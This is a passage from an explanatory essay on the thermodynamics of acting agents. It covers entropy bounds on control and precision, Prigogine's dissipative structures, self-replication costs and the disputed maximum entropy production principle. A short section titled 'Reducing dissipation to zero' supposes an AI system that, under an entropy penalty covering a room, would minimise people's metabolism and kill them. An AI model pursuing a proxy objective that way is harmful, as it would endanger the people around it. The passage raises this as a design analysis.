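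Machta calculated what happens when the controls have to obey the same physics as everything else. His machine moves through a series of settings in small random hops, forwards or backwards. A forward hop creates an extra amount of entropy, δ in units of k, which makes forward hops e^δ times as common as backward ones. If δ is small, the machine wastes entropy by hopping back and forth, because the system it controls has to readjust after every hop. If δ is large, it moves steadily but spends more on each forward hop. When both δ and the hop length ε are small, the entropy produced in moving a distance L is

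ΔS ≈ kL(δ/ε + ε/δ).

The bracketed expression reaches its minimum of 2 when δ equals ε, so the machine produces at least 2kL of entropy on average, however slowly it runs.

L measures distance relative to the system's thermal fluctuations. Bryant and Machta (2019), in *Energy Dissipation Bounds in Autonomous Thermodynamic Systems*, give the example of a particle held by a spring-like force whose centre moves round a circle. L is then the circumference divided by the typical width of the particle's random motion. If the circumference is 100 times that width, each lap produces at least 200k of entropy. Their calculation also includes friction, and it gives a lower bound that is almost the sum of the 2kL minimum and the entropy production that falls with duration. They also find that the controls that produce the least entropy are slightly random, because making the motion perfectly steady would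 produce more entropy than it saved.

This minimum grows only with the square root of the system's size, so it becomes negligible in large systems. Machta applies it to an ideal heat engine containing 10²⁴ gas particles. If the pressure changes twofold at the hot end and the hot side is 1.5 times the temperature of the cold side, his formula gives about 10⁻¹⁰ J/K per cycle. The engine takes in about 10 J/K of entropy with its heat in the same cycle. Machta expects the minimum to matter more for molecular machines than for large engineered machines. He says it would also seem to apply to idealised reversible computers, which are supposed to dissipate nothing when they run slowly.

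The result does not necessarily cover machines that respond to outside signals. Bryant and Machta give the example of bacterial signalling networks that react to changing levels of a chemical around the cell. The chemical change gives the network its direction, so the network does not have to use free energy to set it. Many agents react to their surroundings in this way, so 2kL is not a minimum for all of them.

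### Acting precisely

Friction can be reduced by taking more time, but in many systems the cost of precision cannot. The rule is known as the thermodynamic uncertainty relation:

(entropy produced) × (relative error)² ≥ 2k

*Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes* (2015) introduced the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, which sets the minimum entropy that molecular machines inside cells must produce to achieve a given relative error. The relative error is the standard deviation of the machine's output, such as the number of steps a molecular motor has taken, divided by the average output. A relative error of 1 per cent requires at least 20,000k of entropy, however long the machine takes. Producing that much entropy at 300 K dissipates about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J of heat. Reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as much entropy.

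*Stochastic thermodynamics* (2017) works out the simplest case, a motor that steps forwards at rate a and backwards at rate b. After time t it has advanced (a − b)t steps on average, with a variance of (a + b)t, and has produced k(a − b)t ln(a/b) of entropy. Multiplying the entropy by the squared relative error gives

k ln(a/b) × (a + b)/(a − b).

The time cancels out of the product because running the motor for longer makes the count relatively more precise but produces more entropy in the same proportion. The product approaches its minimum of 2k when the forward and backward rates are nearly equal. If each forward step produces 20k of entropy, backward steps almost never happen and the product is about 20k. Such a motor needs about 10,000 steps to bring its relative error down to 1 per cent, and these steps produce 200,000k of entropy, ten times the minimum for that precision.

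*Thermodynamic optimality of glycolytic oscillations* (2021) lists the conditions for the relation to hold. The output must be a quantity that would change sign if the process ran backwards, such as a current or a count of net steps. The system's next move must depend only on its present state, and whatever drives the system must stay constant. A processor driven by a varying clock signal does not meet the last condition.

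A pendulum clock is another exception. Gopal, Esposito and Freitas (2023), in *Thermodynamic cost of precise timekeeping in an electronic underdamped clock*, explain that physicists have proved the relation only for overdamped systems, where friction is so strong that inertia has no effect. But inertia carries a pendulum through each swing. *Classical pendulum clocks break the thermodynamic uncertainty relation* (2021) describes a simple model of such a clock that keeps better time than the relation allows. Gopal and colleagues designed an electronic version from a resistor, an inductor, a capacitor and a logic gate. The relation holds again in several regimes where the circuit is large.

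The precision of a fully dissipative clock can rise at most in proportion to the entropy it produces per tick. *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics* (2024) presents a quantum clock design whose precision rises exponentially with that entropy. Even this clock has to produce some entropy at every tick. So precision generally requires producing entropy, but 20,000k is not a universal minimum.

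### Controlling something else

An agent often acts to make its surroundings more predictable, for instance by putting scattered objects in their places. In doing so, it lowers the Shannon entropy of whatever it controls. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far it can do this:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve by observing the system before acting, and ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without observing it. ΔH_closed can exceed ΔH_open by at most I(X;C), the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C after the observation, so each bit the controller gathers can remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

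In Touchette and Lloyd's example, the system is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. The controller can't lower the bit's entropy without reading it, because a random bit is just as random after a flip. If the controller reads the bit first and flips it only when it is 1, the bit always ends up as 0, so gathering one bit of information lets the controller remove one bit of entropy.

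Sorting a shuffled pack of cards is a larger version of this. The pack can be in any of 52! orders, so a robot that can only rearrange the cards has to gather at least about 226 bits of information to put them in order. Touchette and Lloyd use Landauer's principle to argue that entropy removed from a system must reappear in the controller or the environment. For the cards, that entropy is only 2 × 10⁻²¹ J/K. A robot arm that gives off one joule of heat during the job adds more than 10¹⁸ times as much entropy to the room.

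An agent can sometimes use dissipation instead of information. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom because friction removes its energy, and nobody has to observe where it started. Touchette and Lloyd note that the controller of the random bit would not need to observe the bit if its actions could be dissipative. The entropy would then go into the surroundings as heat.

Chaotic systems have the opposite problem, because small uncertainties in them keep growing. If the uncertainty about a system doubles at every step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep that uncertainty from growing.

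The theorem covers a single observation followed by a single action. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH_open must be the best result over all starting distributions, because observation changes the distribution the controller acts on. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategies obey the limit. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for physical entropy that covers repeated feedback.

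### An information budget

An agent that learns and acts has to use the same supply of free energy for both. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, combine the two in a single approximate budget:

ΔI_agent + ΔI_env ≲ ΔS_tot/(k ln 2)

ΔI_agent is the information the agent gains about its environment, ΔI_env is the information it imposes on the environment through its actions, and ΔS_tot is the total entropy produced. At 300 K, the agent can gain and impose at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits in total for each joule turned into heat.

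The learning half of the budget has the firmer basis. Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert showed that, under certain assumptions about how a learning system changes, the information it takes in cannot exceed its own entropy change plus the entropy of the heat it gives off, divided by k ln 2. For control, Takahashi and Hayashi argue only that the entropy cost should be of the same order. They also assume that the agent and environment return to the same statistical state after each episode, and that all incoming free energy is counted. They call the budget a conceptual yardstick and do not claim that it holds universally.

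One of their results shows why these assumptions matter. An agent supplied with blank memory can fill it with random bits copied from the environment and give off almost no heat, as Bennett argued of Maxwell's demon. If the energy used to prepare the blank memory isn't counted, there is no limit to how much the agent can learn per joule. The budget therefore applies when the agent reuses its memory, or when the energy used to supply new memory is counted.

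Takahashi and Hayashi also estimate the efficiency of training a language model by comparing two openly released models, Pythia 410M and the larger Pythia 1B. The larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ J more to train. It would compress a test text of a billion tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4.5 × 10⁸ fewer bits than the smaller model would. That is a saving of about 0.1 bits per joule, less than the theoretical limit by a factor of more than 10²¹. The exact figure means little, because a test text ten times as long would give ten times the saving, but no reasonable choice of text would bring the figure close to the limit.

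### In what sense every acting agent raises entropy

The claim that acting agents raise entropy applies to the total entropy of the agent, everything it acts on, and whatever powers and controls it. On average this total cannot fall, although it can fall by chance in a single molecular-scale run, and the agent can lower the entropy of any one part. The second law allows a process to produce no entropy, but a process can only approach this limit by becoming infinitely slow. If Norton is right, an agent that drives its own actions must produce some entropy even then. Machta's calculation gives the same result for machines not directed by outside signals.

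Although acting raises entropy, total entropy can still end up lower than it would have been without the agent. An agent that switches off a forgotten heater, for example, produces a little entropy but prevents much more.

Real agents also produce far more entropy than the minimum. The human brain runs on about 20 W, which at body temperature produces around 0.065 J/K of entropy every second, or 5 × 10²¹ k. That would be enough for more than 10²¹ molecular steps at Norton's figure of 3k each. This far above the minimum, the entropy an agent produces depends mainly on its hardware, how fast it works and how much matter it moves, and hardly at all on how many choices it makes.

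## How ordered systems persist by exporting entropy

People and other animals produce entropy even while they sleep, because their bodies need a constant supply of free energy to stay intact. A crystal can keep its shape for millions of years without one. The Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine coined the term "dissipative structure" for an ordered pattern that lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. He won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), singled out his theory of these structures.

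In Prigogine's account, a system close to equilibrium tends towards a uniform state, and any pattern in it dies away. Further from equilibrium, the uniform state can become unstable. A small random disturbance then grows into a pattern, and the flow of energy maintains it.

### Convection cells

The standard example is a thin layer of fluid between two flat plates, with the lower plate kept warmer than the upper. Fluid near the bottom expands, becomes lighter than the fluid above it and tends to rise. Viscosity slows it, and it loses heat to the cooler fluid around it. While the temperature difference between the plates is small, these two effects keep the fluid still, and heat crosses the layer by conduction alone. Above a critical difference, warm fluid rises faster than it can cool, and the whole layer begins to turn over.

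The threshold depends on a single quantity, the Rayleigh number:

Ra = gαd³ΔT/(νκ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which the fluid expands per degree, d is the depth of the layer, ΔT is the temperature difference, ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through it. Between solid plates, convection begins when Ra exceeds about 1,708. For water 5 mm deep at room temperature, that requires a temperature difference of about 1 K. Doubling the depth reduces the required difference to an eighth.

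The moving fluid forms parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, and neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions. In *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life*, Anderson and Stein (1981) describe this as broken symmetry, because each roll turns in one direction even though the equations are the same for both directions.

Just below the threshold, a square metre of this water conducts about 120 W. If the plates are at 294 K and 293 K, the heat brings 120/294 = 0.4082 J/K of entropy into the water every second and takes 120/293 = 0.4096 J/K out. Because the water is in a steady state, its own entropy does not change, so the layer must produce and export the difference, about 0.0014 J/K per second. Above the threshold, the rolls carry additional heat. If they raise the heat flow by half while the plate temperatures stay the same, entropy production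 also rises by half. Once the plates reach equal temperatures, viscosity stops the rolls within minutes.

### The entropy balance of a resting person

The same entropy balance applies to a human body. An adult's entropy hardly changes from one day to the next, so the body must export all the entropy it produces, plus any that arrives with food and air. A resting adult gives off about 100 W of heat at around 300 K. This heat carries 100/300 ≈ 0.33 J/K of entropy into the surroundings every second, or about 29,000 J/K a day, roughly what 24 kg of ice gains by melting. The free energy that food supplies is within a few per cent of the heat it releases, so the body also produces entropy at close to this rate.

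The body therefore stays as ordered as before while total entropy rises. A 70 kg person in a perfectly insulating suit would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour and die within hours.

Erwin Schrödinger made this view of life famous in the 1940s. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to define living things as open systems, far from equilibrium, that build complex internal structures while increasing the entropy of their environments. The definition also requires genetic information and the capacity to evolve, which convection cells lack.

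### The minimum entropy production theorem

Dissipative structures have to produce entropy, which raises the question of whether the rate of production determines which structure forms. Prigogine published a theorem of this kind in 1947, which states that near equilibrium, a system settles into the steady state with the lowest entropy production that its external constraints allow.

The proof treats each flow J, such as a flow of heat or matter, as a response to forces X, such as differences in temperature or pressure. Entropy production is the sum of each flow multiplied by its force. Near equilibrium the flows are proportional to the forces, so with two of each,

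J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂
J₂ = L₂₁X₁ + L₂₂X₂.

Lars Onsager had shown that L₁₂ = L₂₁, which gives a rate of entropy production of

σ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂².

Suppose a porous plug joins two vessels of gas, and a heater keeps one vessel hotter than the other. This fixes the thermal force X₁, but the force X₂, which comes from the pressure difference, can change. The derivative of σ with respect to X₂ is 2(L₁₂X₁ + L₂₂X₂), or 2J₂. Gas seeps through the plug until the pressure difference is large enough to stop it. At that point J₂ is zero and σ is at its minimum, which is above zero because heat still flows from the hot vessel to the cold one.

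The theorem requires the linear laws, Onsager's symmetry and coefficients L that stay constant as the forces change. Ordinary heat conduction does not quite meet the last condition. *Energy conversion theorems for some linear steady-states* (2021) gives its coefficient as L = λT², where λ is the material's thermal conductivity, so L varies with temperature. In a rod of constant conductivity with ends at 300 K and 400 K, the steady temperature at the midpoint is 350 K, whereas entropy production would be lowest with the midpoint at about 346 K. The steady state produces only 0.7 per cent more entropy than the minimum, and the gap shrinks as the ends approach the same temperature.

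Convection departs much further from the theorem. The heat that moving fluid carries depends on its speed multiplied by how much warmer it is than its surroundings, so heat flow is no longer proportional to the temperature difference. Above the threshold, a motionless layer would still satisfy the equations of fluid motion, but it is unstable, so any disturbance sets the rolls going. If the experimenter fixes the plate temperatures, the rolls produce more entropy than the still layer would. If the experimenter fixes the heat flow instead, the rolls reduce the temperature difference and entropy production falls.

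Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, tested the minimum entropy production principle without assuming that a system is near equilibrium. They studied systems that hop at random among a set of states while an outside source of energy drives some of the hops. The steady state has the lowest possible entropy production only if every state contributes to entropy production at the same rate. Even a three-state model can easily violate this condition. But in large random networks where most states connect directly to one another, steady-state entropy production came close to the minimum. It was further from the minimum in networks with few connections. The theorem can therefore be a good approximation outside the conditions of its proof, but it isn't reliable there.

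### Entropy production and the choice of pattern

Rolf Landauer, who proposed the bound on erasing information, raised a more general objection in 1975. Some systems have two stable states, and random fluctuations occasionally move them from one to the other. Landauer pointed out that the frequency of these transitions can change even if nothing changes near either state. A quantity that depends only on conditions near the stable states, such as their entropy production, therefore cannot determine which state is more probable.

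For example, suppose a particle can rest in either of two equally deep valleys, A and B, with a hill 10 kT high between them. At a uniform temperature, it spends half its time in each. Now suppose someone doubles the temperature along a stretch of the slope on A's side that accounts for 4 kT of the climb. The particle now climbs this stretch as easily as if it were 2 kT high, so it spends e² ≈ 7 times as long in B as in A, even though conditions inside the two valleys have not changed.

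Landauer also noted that a linear circuit with only one steady state need not minimise entropy production. When a battery is wired to a coil and a resistor, for example, the current starts at zero and builds up to a constant value, so the resistor produces no entropy at first and produces it fastest in the steady state. The coil gives the current a kind of inertia, which Prigogine's theorem leaves out.

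Anderson and Stein doubted that a theory of dissipative structures existed. At equilibrium, physicists can find a material's structure by minimising its free energy, and the same theory explains why a crystal is rigid, so that pushing one end moves the other. Prigogine's school hoped to find a similar function for driven systems, one whose maximum or minimum would determine the pattern. Anderson and Stein judged that this idea was wrong in the few cases where it had a definite meaning.

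Anderson and Stein also questioned whether the patterns are stable without an apparatus to maintain them. Experimenters had found irregular motion even in convection that looked calm. A laser can produce a single regular wave, but only if someone positions its mirrors very carefully, and natural lasers in space do not seem to produce one. They concluded that driven patterns in open surroundings would inevitably become chaotic.

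Prigogine's school can fairly reply that the minimum theorem was meant only for systems near equilibrium. For systems further away, they proposed a separate stability test based on "excess entropy", which measures how entropy changes when a small disturbance moves a system off its steady state. Grégoire Nicolis and Prigogine maintained in 1979 that this quantity is a Liapunov function, meaning it changes in only one direction as a system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. *The "Excess Entropy" around Nonequilibrium Steady States* gives a simple counterexample.

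The theory also fits poorly with one of the examples most often used to illustrate it, the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture in which waves of colour can spread. Under Prigogine's theory, the waves should appear because the uniform mixture has become unstable. *Dissipative structures* (1997), an entry on the physics website Notebooks, cites the biologist Arthur Winfree's observation that the uniform mixture is perfectly stable until something disturbs it.

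Much of Prigogine's account survives. Convection cells and chemical waves exist and need a flow of free energy, and instability explains how convection starts. None of this depends on a rule that entropy production is minimised or maximised. A system's rate of entropy production is not enough on its own to identify its pattern or predict how long the pattern will last. Anderson and Stein also acknowledged life as one clear case of a stable dissipative structure.

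### The heat of self-replication

Living things copy themselves as well as maintaining themselves. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower bound on the entropy this produces. It begins with a result for any change from one large-scale condition, I, to another, II:

ΔS ≥ k ln(P_forward/P_reverse)

P_forward is the probability that a system in condition I will be in condition II after a given time, and P_reverse is the probability of going from II back to I in the same time. The harder a change is to undo, the more entropy it has to produce. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the same relation from different assumptions and considered its physical basis sound.

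For replication, condition I contains one replicator and condition II contains two. If each replicator makes copies at rate g, and a new copy reverts to the exact materials it came from at rate δ, the bound becomes

ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ).

England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers in an hour and takes about four years to break down. He estimated that making each copy must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole of heat, compared with about 10 in experiments. DNA lasts far longer, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16, more than it can supply.

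England also made a more ambitious estimate for the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides in about 20 minutes and contains around 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together. To reverse a division, one cell would have to turn back into food. England could not calculate the probability of that, but he argued that it must be lower than the probability of every peptide bond in the cell breaking by chance. A single bond lasts about 600 years. The surviving cell would normally go on to divide, so he doubled the exponent to cover the disintegration of one of its offspring. This puts P_reverse at no more than about e^(−6.7×10¹⁰).

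The bacterium must therefore produce at least 6.7 × 10¹⁰ k of entropy, or 42k per peptide bond. Its measured heat output is 220 kT per bond, which England describes as less than six times the physical minimum. England's 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* used the same measurement but a different model of how the cell falls apart, and found a factor of less than three.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general result but not its usual interpretation as a link between heat and the rates at which organisms multiply and die. Suppose a molecule X turns raw material A into another X. The reverse reaction needs two copies of X to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population and is not fixed per copy. A fixed rate per copy would require X to turn back into A on its own. But if X disappeared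 mainly in this way, thermodynamics would require most new copies to form by the reverse reaction, directly from A, and X would not be a replicator.

Real organisms decay into waste through processes unrelated to the ones that built them. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. If δ is set to that rate, England's formula gives a minimum of only 7.6k of entropy per division, while the cell actually produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k. This bound is more than 40 billion times too low, which makes it almost uninformative about bacteria. The larger bound of 6.7 × 10¹⁰ k depends on England's guess about an event nobody will ever observe.

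Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, add that an organism gives off heat by being alive, whether or not it reproduces. A bound on replication does not cover this heat, which includes the 100 W given off by a resting adult.

### The information a system needs to survive

Many organisms also need information about their surroundings to survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure how much. They define a system's viability as the negative of the Shannon entropy of its distribution over possible states, so viability is high when the system reliably stays within a small set of states. An organism can function in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms; for *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of one in 2^46,000,000. Low entropy is therefore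 necessary for survival but not sufficient, because a system can also stay reliably in states where it no longer works.

That estimate amounts to 46 million bits, or about 3 × 10⁷ k of thermodynamic entropy. A dividing bacterium produces roughly ten thousand times as much, so the heat an organism gives off is a poor measure of how ordered it is.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert test whether a system's information matters by imagining that the correlations between the system and its environment are scrambled, then checking the system's viability later. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to have crumbled a year later. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air fares about the same over the next hour, even though it needs a constant flow of free energy. But a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die if it wakes up in a different forest. Information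 therefore has high value for the bird's viability and almost none for that of the rock or the hurricane.

The next step is to scramble as much of the information as possible without reducing viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call what is left semantic information. Suppose an animal knows which of two places contains food and also has 1,000 bits of information about its environment that make no difference to its survival. Only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic information. That bit may take very little free energy to acquire yet lead the animal to a large supply. Information can also be harmful, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

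The results depend on where the researcher draws the system's boundary, what timescale they choose, and how they define viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss several alternative definitions. One measures a system's distance from equilibrium by its internal flows or its entropy production, but they caution that these have no clear relationship to how well a system can maintain itself. On their account, an autonomous agent actively maintains itself, typically by sensing its environment and responding, whereas a convection cell appears wherever the conditions are right.

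### Reducing dissipation to zero

Unlike a rock, which can persist without producing entropy, an agent must produce entropy to keep sensing and acting. Under a heavy enough penalty on its own entropy production, an AI system would do best by switching itself off. Someone could switch the machine on again, because a drive keeps its data without power.

A penalty on all the entropy produced in a room would include the entropy produced by the people in it. At the rate used earlier, 0.1 per J/K for a task worth at most 1, the penalty for one resting person would equal the task's maximum value after 30 seconds. Unlike seeds and frozen embryos, an adult human cannot survive with almost no metabolism, so an agent that reduced a person's entropy production to zero would kill them.

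## Do driven systems maximise their entropy production?

Several researchers have proposed the maximum entropy production principle (MEPP), the opposite of Prigogine's minimum entropy production theorem. Under this principle, driven systems in general settle into the steady state that produces entropy fastest. Its supporters have applied it to the climate, crystal growth and the evolution of life. Martyushev (2021), in *Maximum entropy production principle*, calls it extremely effective, but many physicists doubt that it is true. If it were a law of nature, it might seem impossible to build an AI system that produces little entropy.

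### Three claims about entropy

MEPP differs from both the second law and a stronger claim by Rod Swenson, though people often confuse them. Under the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average, but it may rise at any rate. MEPP concerns that rate in the steady state that a system ends up in. Swenson's "law of maximum entropy production" covers the whole route to that state. He holds that, at every moment, a system changes in whichever available way raises entropy fastest. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) draws this distinction between MEPP and Swenson's claim.

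Convection cells show how the claims differ. A heated layer of fluid satisfies the second law whether it is still or turning over, so evidence for the second law is not evidence for MEPP or Swenson's claim. Between plates at fixed temperatures, convection rolls produce more entropy than still fluid, as MEPP would predict. Swenson's claim also applies to the period when the rolls are forming. MEPP's success here may not generalise. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, notes that nobody has proved that the most stable of several steady states always has the highest entropy production, and doubts that it generally does.

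### Paltridge's climate model

The best-known application of MEPP is a climate model that Garth Paltridge published in 1975. The Sun heats the tropics more than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the heat polewards. Calculating how much they carry normally means working out how the air and water move. Hoping to avoid this, Paltridge divided the Earth into ten boxes from pole to pole and required energy to balance in each. That left several unknowns, including the cloud cover, the surface temperature and the heat flowing between latitudes.

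To settle them, Paltridge chose the values that gave the lowest net inflow of entropy, or equivalently the highest net outflow. In a steady state, the net outflow equals the entropy produced inside, so he was in effect maximising entropy production. Rodgers, a critic, pointed this out the following year. Singh and O'Neill (2022), in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*, report that the model gave realistic heat flows between latitudes.

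Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production*, gives a version with only two boxes, which makes the method easy to follow. Sunlight delivers power f to a tropical box and none to a polar box, and heat flows from the first to the second at rate h. Each box radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so T₁ is proportional to (f − h)^(1/4) and T₂ to h^(1/4). The flow between the boxes produces entropy at the rate

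σ = h(1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

σ is zero when h is zero, because no heat moves, and when h is half of f, because both boxes have the same temperature. It is largest at h ≈ 0.199f. If the tropical box is at 300 K, this puts the polar box at about 212 K. According to MEPP, the winds and currents will carry this much heat, whatever the details of their motion.

In 1978 Paltridge extended his model to a two-dimensional map with 380 energy flows between boxes. The extended model matched the global pattern of temperature and cloud surprisingly well. Some of that success probably came from using observed values for how much sunlight each region reflects. Its ocean heat flows were still quite different from the measured ones in some regions.

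A more serious problem is that Paltridge counted only the entropy produced by horizontal heat flow. Singh and O'Neill point out that the vast majority of the Earth's entropy production is associated with vertical flows. Applying MEPP to these flows often gives impossible results, such as air so unstable that it would immediately overturn, or layers of atmosphere that destroy entropy. Dewar says the quantity to maximise includes both vertical and horizontal heat transport, so supporters who rely on him cannot leave the vertical part out. Dewar counted two studies of vertical heat flow, from 1997 and 2002, as support for MEPP, but Singh and O'Neill cite the same two among their examples of unphysical predictions.

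The method also predicts change poorly. One early study used it to calculate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide and found almost no warming at the poles, because the model left out the melting of reflective ice. Paltridge and his colleagues tried again in 2007 with a more complete model, which predicted an implausible loss of cloud. The principle also does not account for a planet's size or rotation speed, though both strongly affect the circulation of its atmosphere. Researchers can add these facts as constraints, but with enough constraints the answer no longer depends on the principle. Singh and O'Neill conclude that there is insufficient basis for accepting the principle.

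### Ziegler's version and its limits

Hans Ziegler's narrower version of MEPP describes how flows respond to forces at one place in a material, not the state of a whole planet. For given forces, the flows take the values that maximise entropy production, under the constraint that the production equals the sum of each flow multiplied by its force.

For example, suppose a 6 V battery drives currents J₁ and J₂ through two resistors, of 2 Ω and 3 Ω, connected side by side. At a fixed temperature, entropy production is proportional to the heat given off, so maximising one maximises the other. The heat must equal the power from the battery:

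2J₁² + 3J₂² = 6(J₁ + J₂).

Many pairs of currents satisfy this equation. For example, two equal currents of 2.4 A satisfy it and give off 28.8 W of heat. The pair that gives off the most heat, 30 W, is 3 A and 2 A, which are the currents that Ohm's law predicts.

The same circuit shows why a maximum principle and a minimum principle can both be correct near equilibrium. If the total current is fixed at 5 A, the split into 3 A and 2 A gives off less heat than any other. An even split would give off 31.25 W. Both calculations give the same currents but compare them with different alternatives. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) also treats the contradiction between the two principles as only apparent.

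*Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (Polettini, 2013) proves Ziegler's principle for systems whose flows are proportional to the forces. In these systems, the principle amounts to Onsager's symmetry, which means that the first force affects the second flow exactly as much as the second force affects the first flow. To see why, suppose the flows J₁ and J₂ are related to the forces by X₁ = J₁ + ωJ₂ and X₂ = J₂ − ωJ₁, where ω measures the departure from symmetry. Entropy production for given forces is then (X₁² + X₂²)/(1 + ω²), which is highest when ω is zero.

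Outside that range the principle can fail. In Polettini's example, water flows smoothly through one pipe and turbulently through another, unconnected pipe. The pressure needed to drive the smooth flow is proportional to the flow, while the turbulent one needs pressure proportional to the square of the flow. In units where both flows and both pressures equal 1, Ziegler's principle gives pressures of 0.8 for the smooth flow and 1.2 for the turbulent one. Both are wrong by 20 per cent, and each depends on the flow in the other pipe. Polettini also shows that the principle requires many further symmetries in how flows respond to stronger forces, and describes a system with only three states that lacks them.

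Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, reply to critics by narrowing the principle's scope. They hold that Ziegler's principle gives only the local relation between forces and flows, and only where each small region is close to equilibrium. Each force must also correspond to exactly one flow, so the principle does not cover the change from smooth to turbulent flow. Finally, it applies only to processes that influence one another, which excludes the two separate pipes and many of the chemical reactions that critics have used as counterexamples.

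These restrictions exclude the pipes, but they also exclude the application that made MEPP famous. Paltridge maximised entropy production over the whole planet, which a local principle does not justify. Martyushev and Seleznev suggest that his method worked because heat flows in his model were nearly proportional to the forces driving them, so maximising the total gave much the same result as maximising locally, but they admit that they have no final answer. They also describe Ziegler's principle as proved for flows proportional to the forces and as a working hypothesis for other flows.

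For the cases that Ziegler left out, they propose a broader principle that a system maximises local entropy production at each stage of its development. In their example, a crystal growing from a solution begins as a regular solid with flat faces, but beyond a certain size this shape becomes unstable and the crystal grows branches. They cite calculations in which this change maximises local entropy production. The broader principle has no general proof, so the case for it depends on examples like this one.

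### Dewar's derivation from information theory

MEPP would be much more convincing if someone could derive it from accepted physics. Dewar attempted this in 2003, using a method for reasoning from incomplete information that the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. Jaynes's rule is to use the probability distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other would add an assumption. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one sixth.

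Dewar applied the rule to the histories of a system. A path, in this sense, is a full record of how every particle in a system moves over a period τ, and path entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over possible paths. Dewar fixed the average starting state and the average flows of energy and matter across the boundary, then found the distribution with the highest path entropy. Apart from a factor for its two ends, a path that produces entropy at rate σ has a probability proportional to

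e^(τσ/2k).

Running a path backwards reverses the sign of σ. A path that produces 10k of entropy is therefore e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as its reverse. This ratio agrees with the fluctuation theorem, which other physicists had already derived and tested.

To get from there to MEPP, Dewar first shows that the path entropy is approximately ln W, where W is the number of paths whose entropy production equals the average. He then assumes that W increases with entropy production. If so, the steady state with the highest path entropy also produces entropy fastest.

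Bruers tested this assumption on a simple model in which a fixed amount of something moves between sites at every step, either forwards or backwards. Over ten steps, there are 252 ways to make five moves forwards and five back between two sites, but only 45 ways to make eight forwards and two back. In this model, a stronger net flow produces more entropy but can arise through fewer paths, so W falls as entropy production rises. Near equilibrium, Dewar's argument then leads to minimum entropy production.

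Dewar published another derivation in 2005. It approximates the distribution of flows as a bell curve around their average, and applies this approximation to reversed flows too. A flow and its reverse can both be close to the average only if the average is close to zero, so Bruers concludes that the derivation holds only near equilibrium. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker made a similar criticism in 2007, and Dewar conceded the point in 2009.

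Paquette (2017), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, objects to the starting point of both derivations. Dewar's distribution gives the same probability to any two paths that have the same starting state and the same average flows across the boundary. Paquette considers a particle in a fluid that starts at rest, speeds up and slows to rest again. Its energy ends where it began, however fast the particle went in between, so Dewar's rule makes a gentle excursion and a violent one equally likely. But the fluid's random kicks have to supply the motion, and strong kicks are rare. If a gentle excursion has a probability proportional to e⁻⁵, one that reaches twice the speed has a probability proportional to e⁻²⁰, about three million times smaller. This objection is the most damaging of the three because it applies before Dewar makes any of the approximations that the other two concern.

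Even a sound derivation might not have justified Paltridge's method. Bruers points out that Paltridge maximised only the entropy production from an unknown process, not the total. For example, a 10 V battery might drive a current through a known 5 Ω resistor and then an unknown one. Maximising the heat from the unknown resistor gives it a resistance of 5 Ω, and each resistor then gives off 5 W. Maximising the total heat gives the unknown resistor zero resistance, and the known one then gives off 20 W. A researcher has to decide which of these to maximise before using MEPP to predict anything.

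*Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) argues that MEPP must be derivable from Jaynes's method because it describes reproducible behaviour. This conclusion follows only if driven systems reliably behave as MEPP predicts, which is the point in dispute.

### A law or a rule of inference

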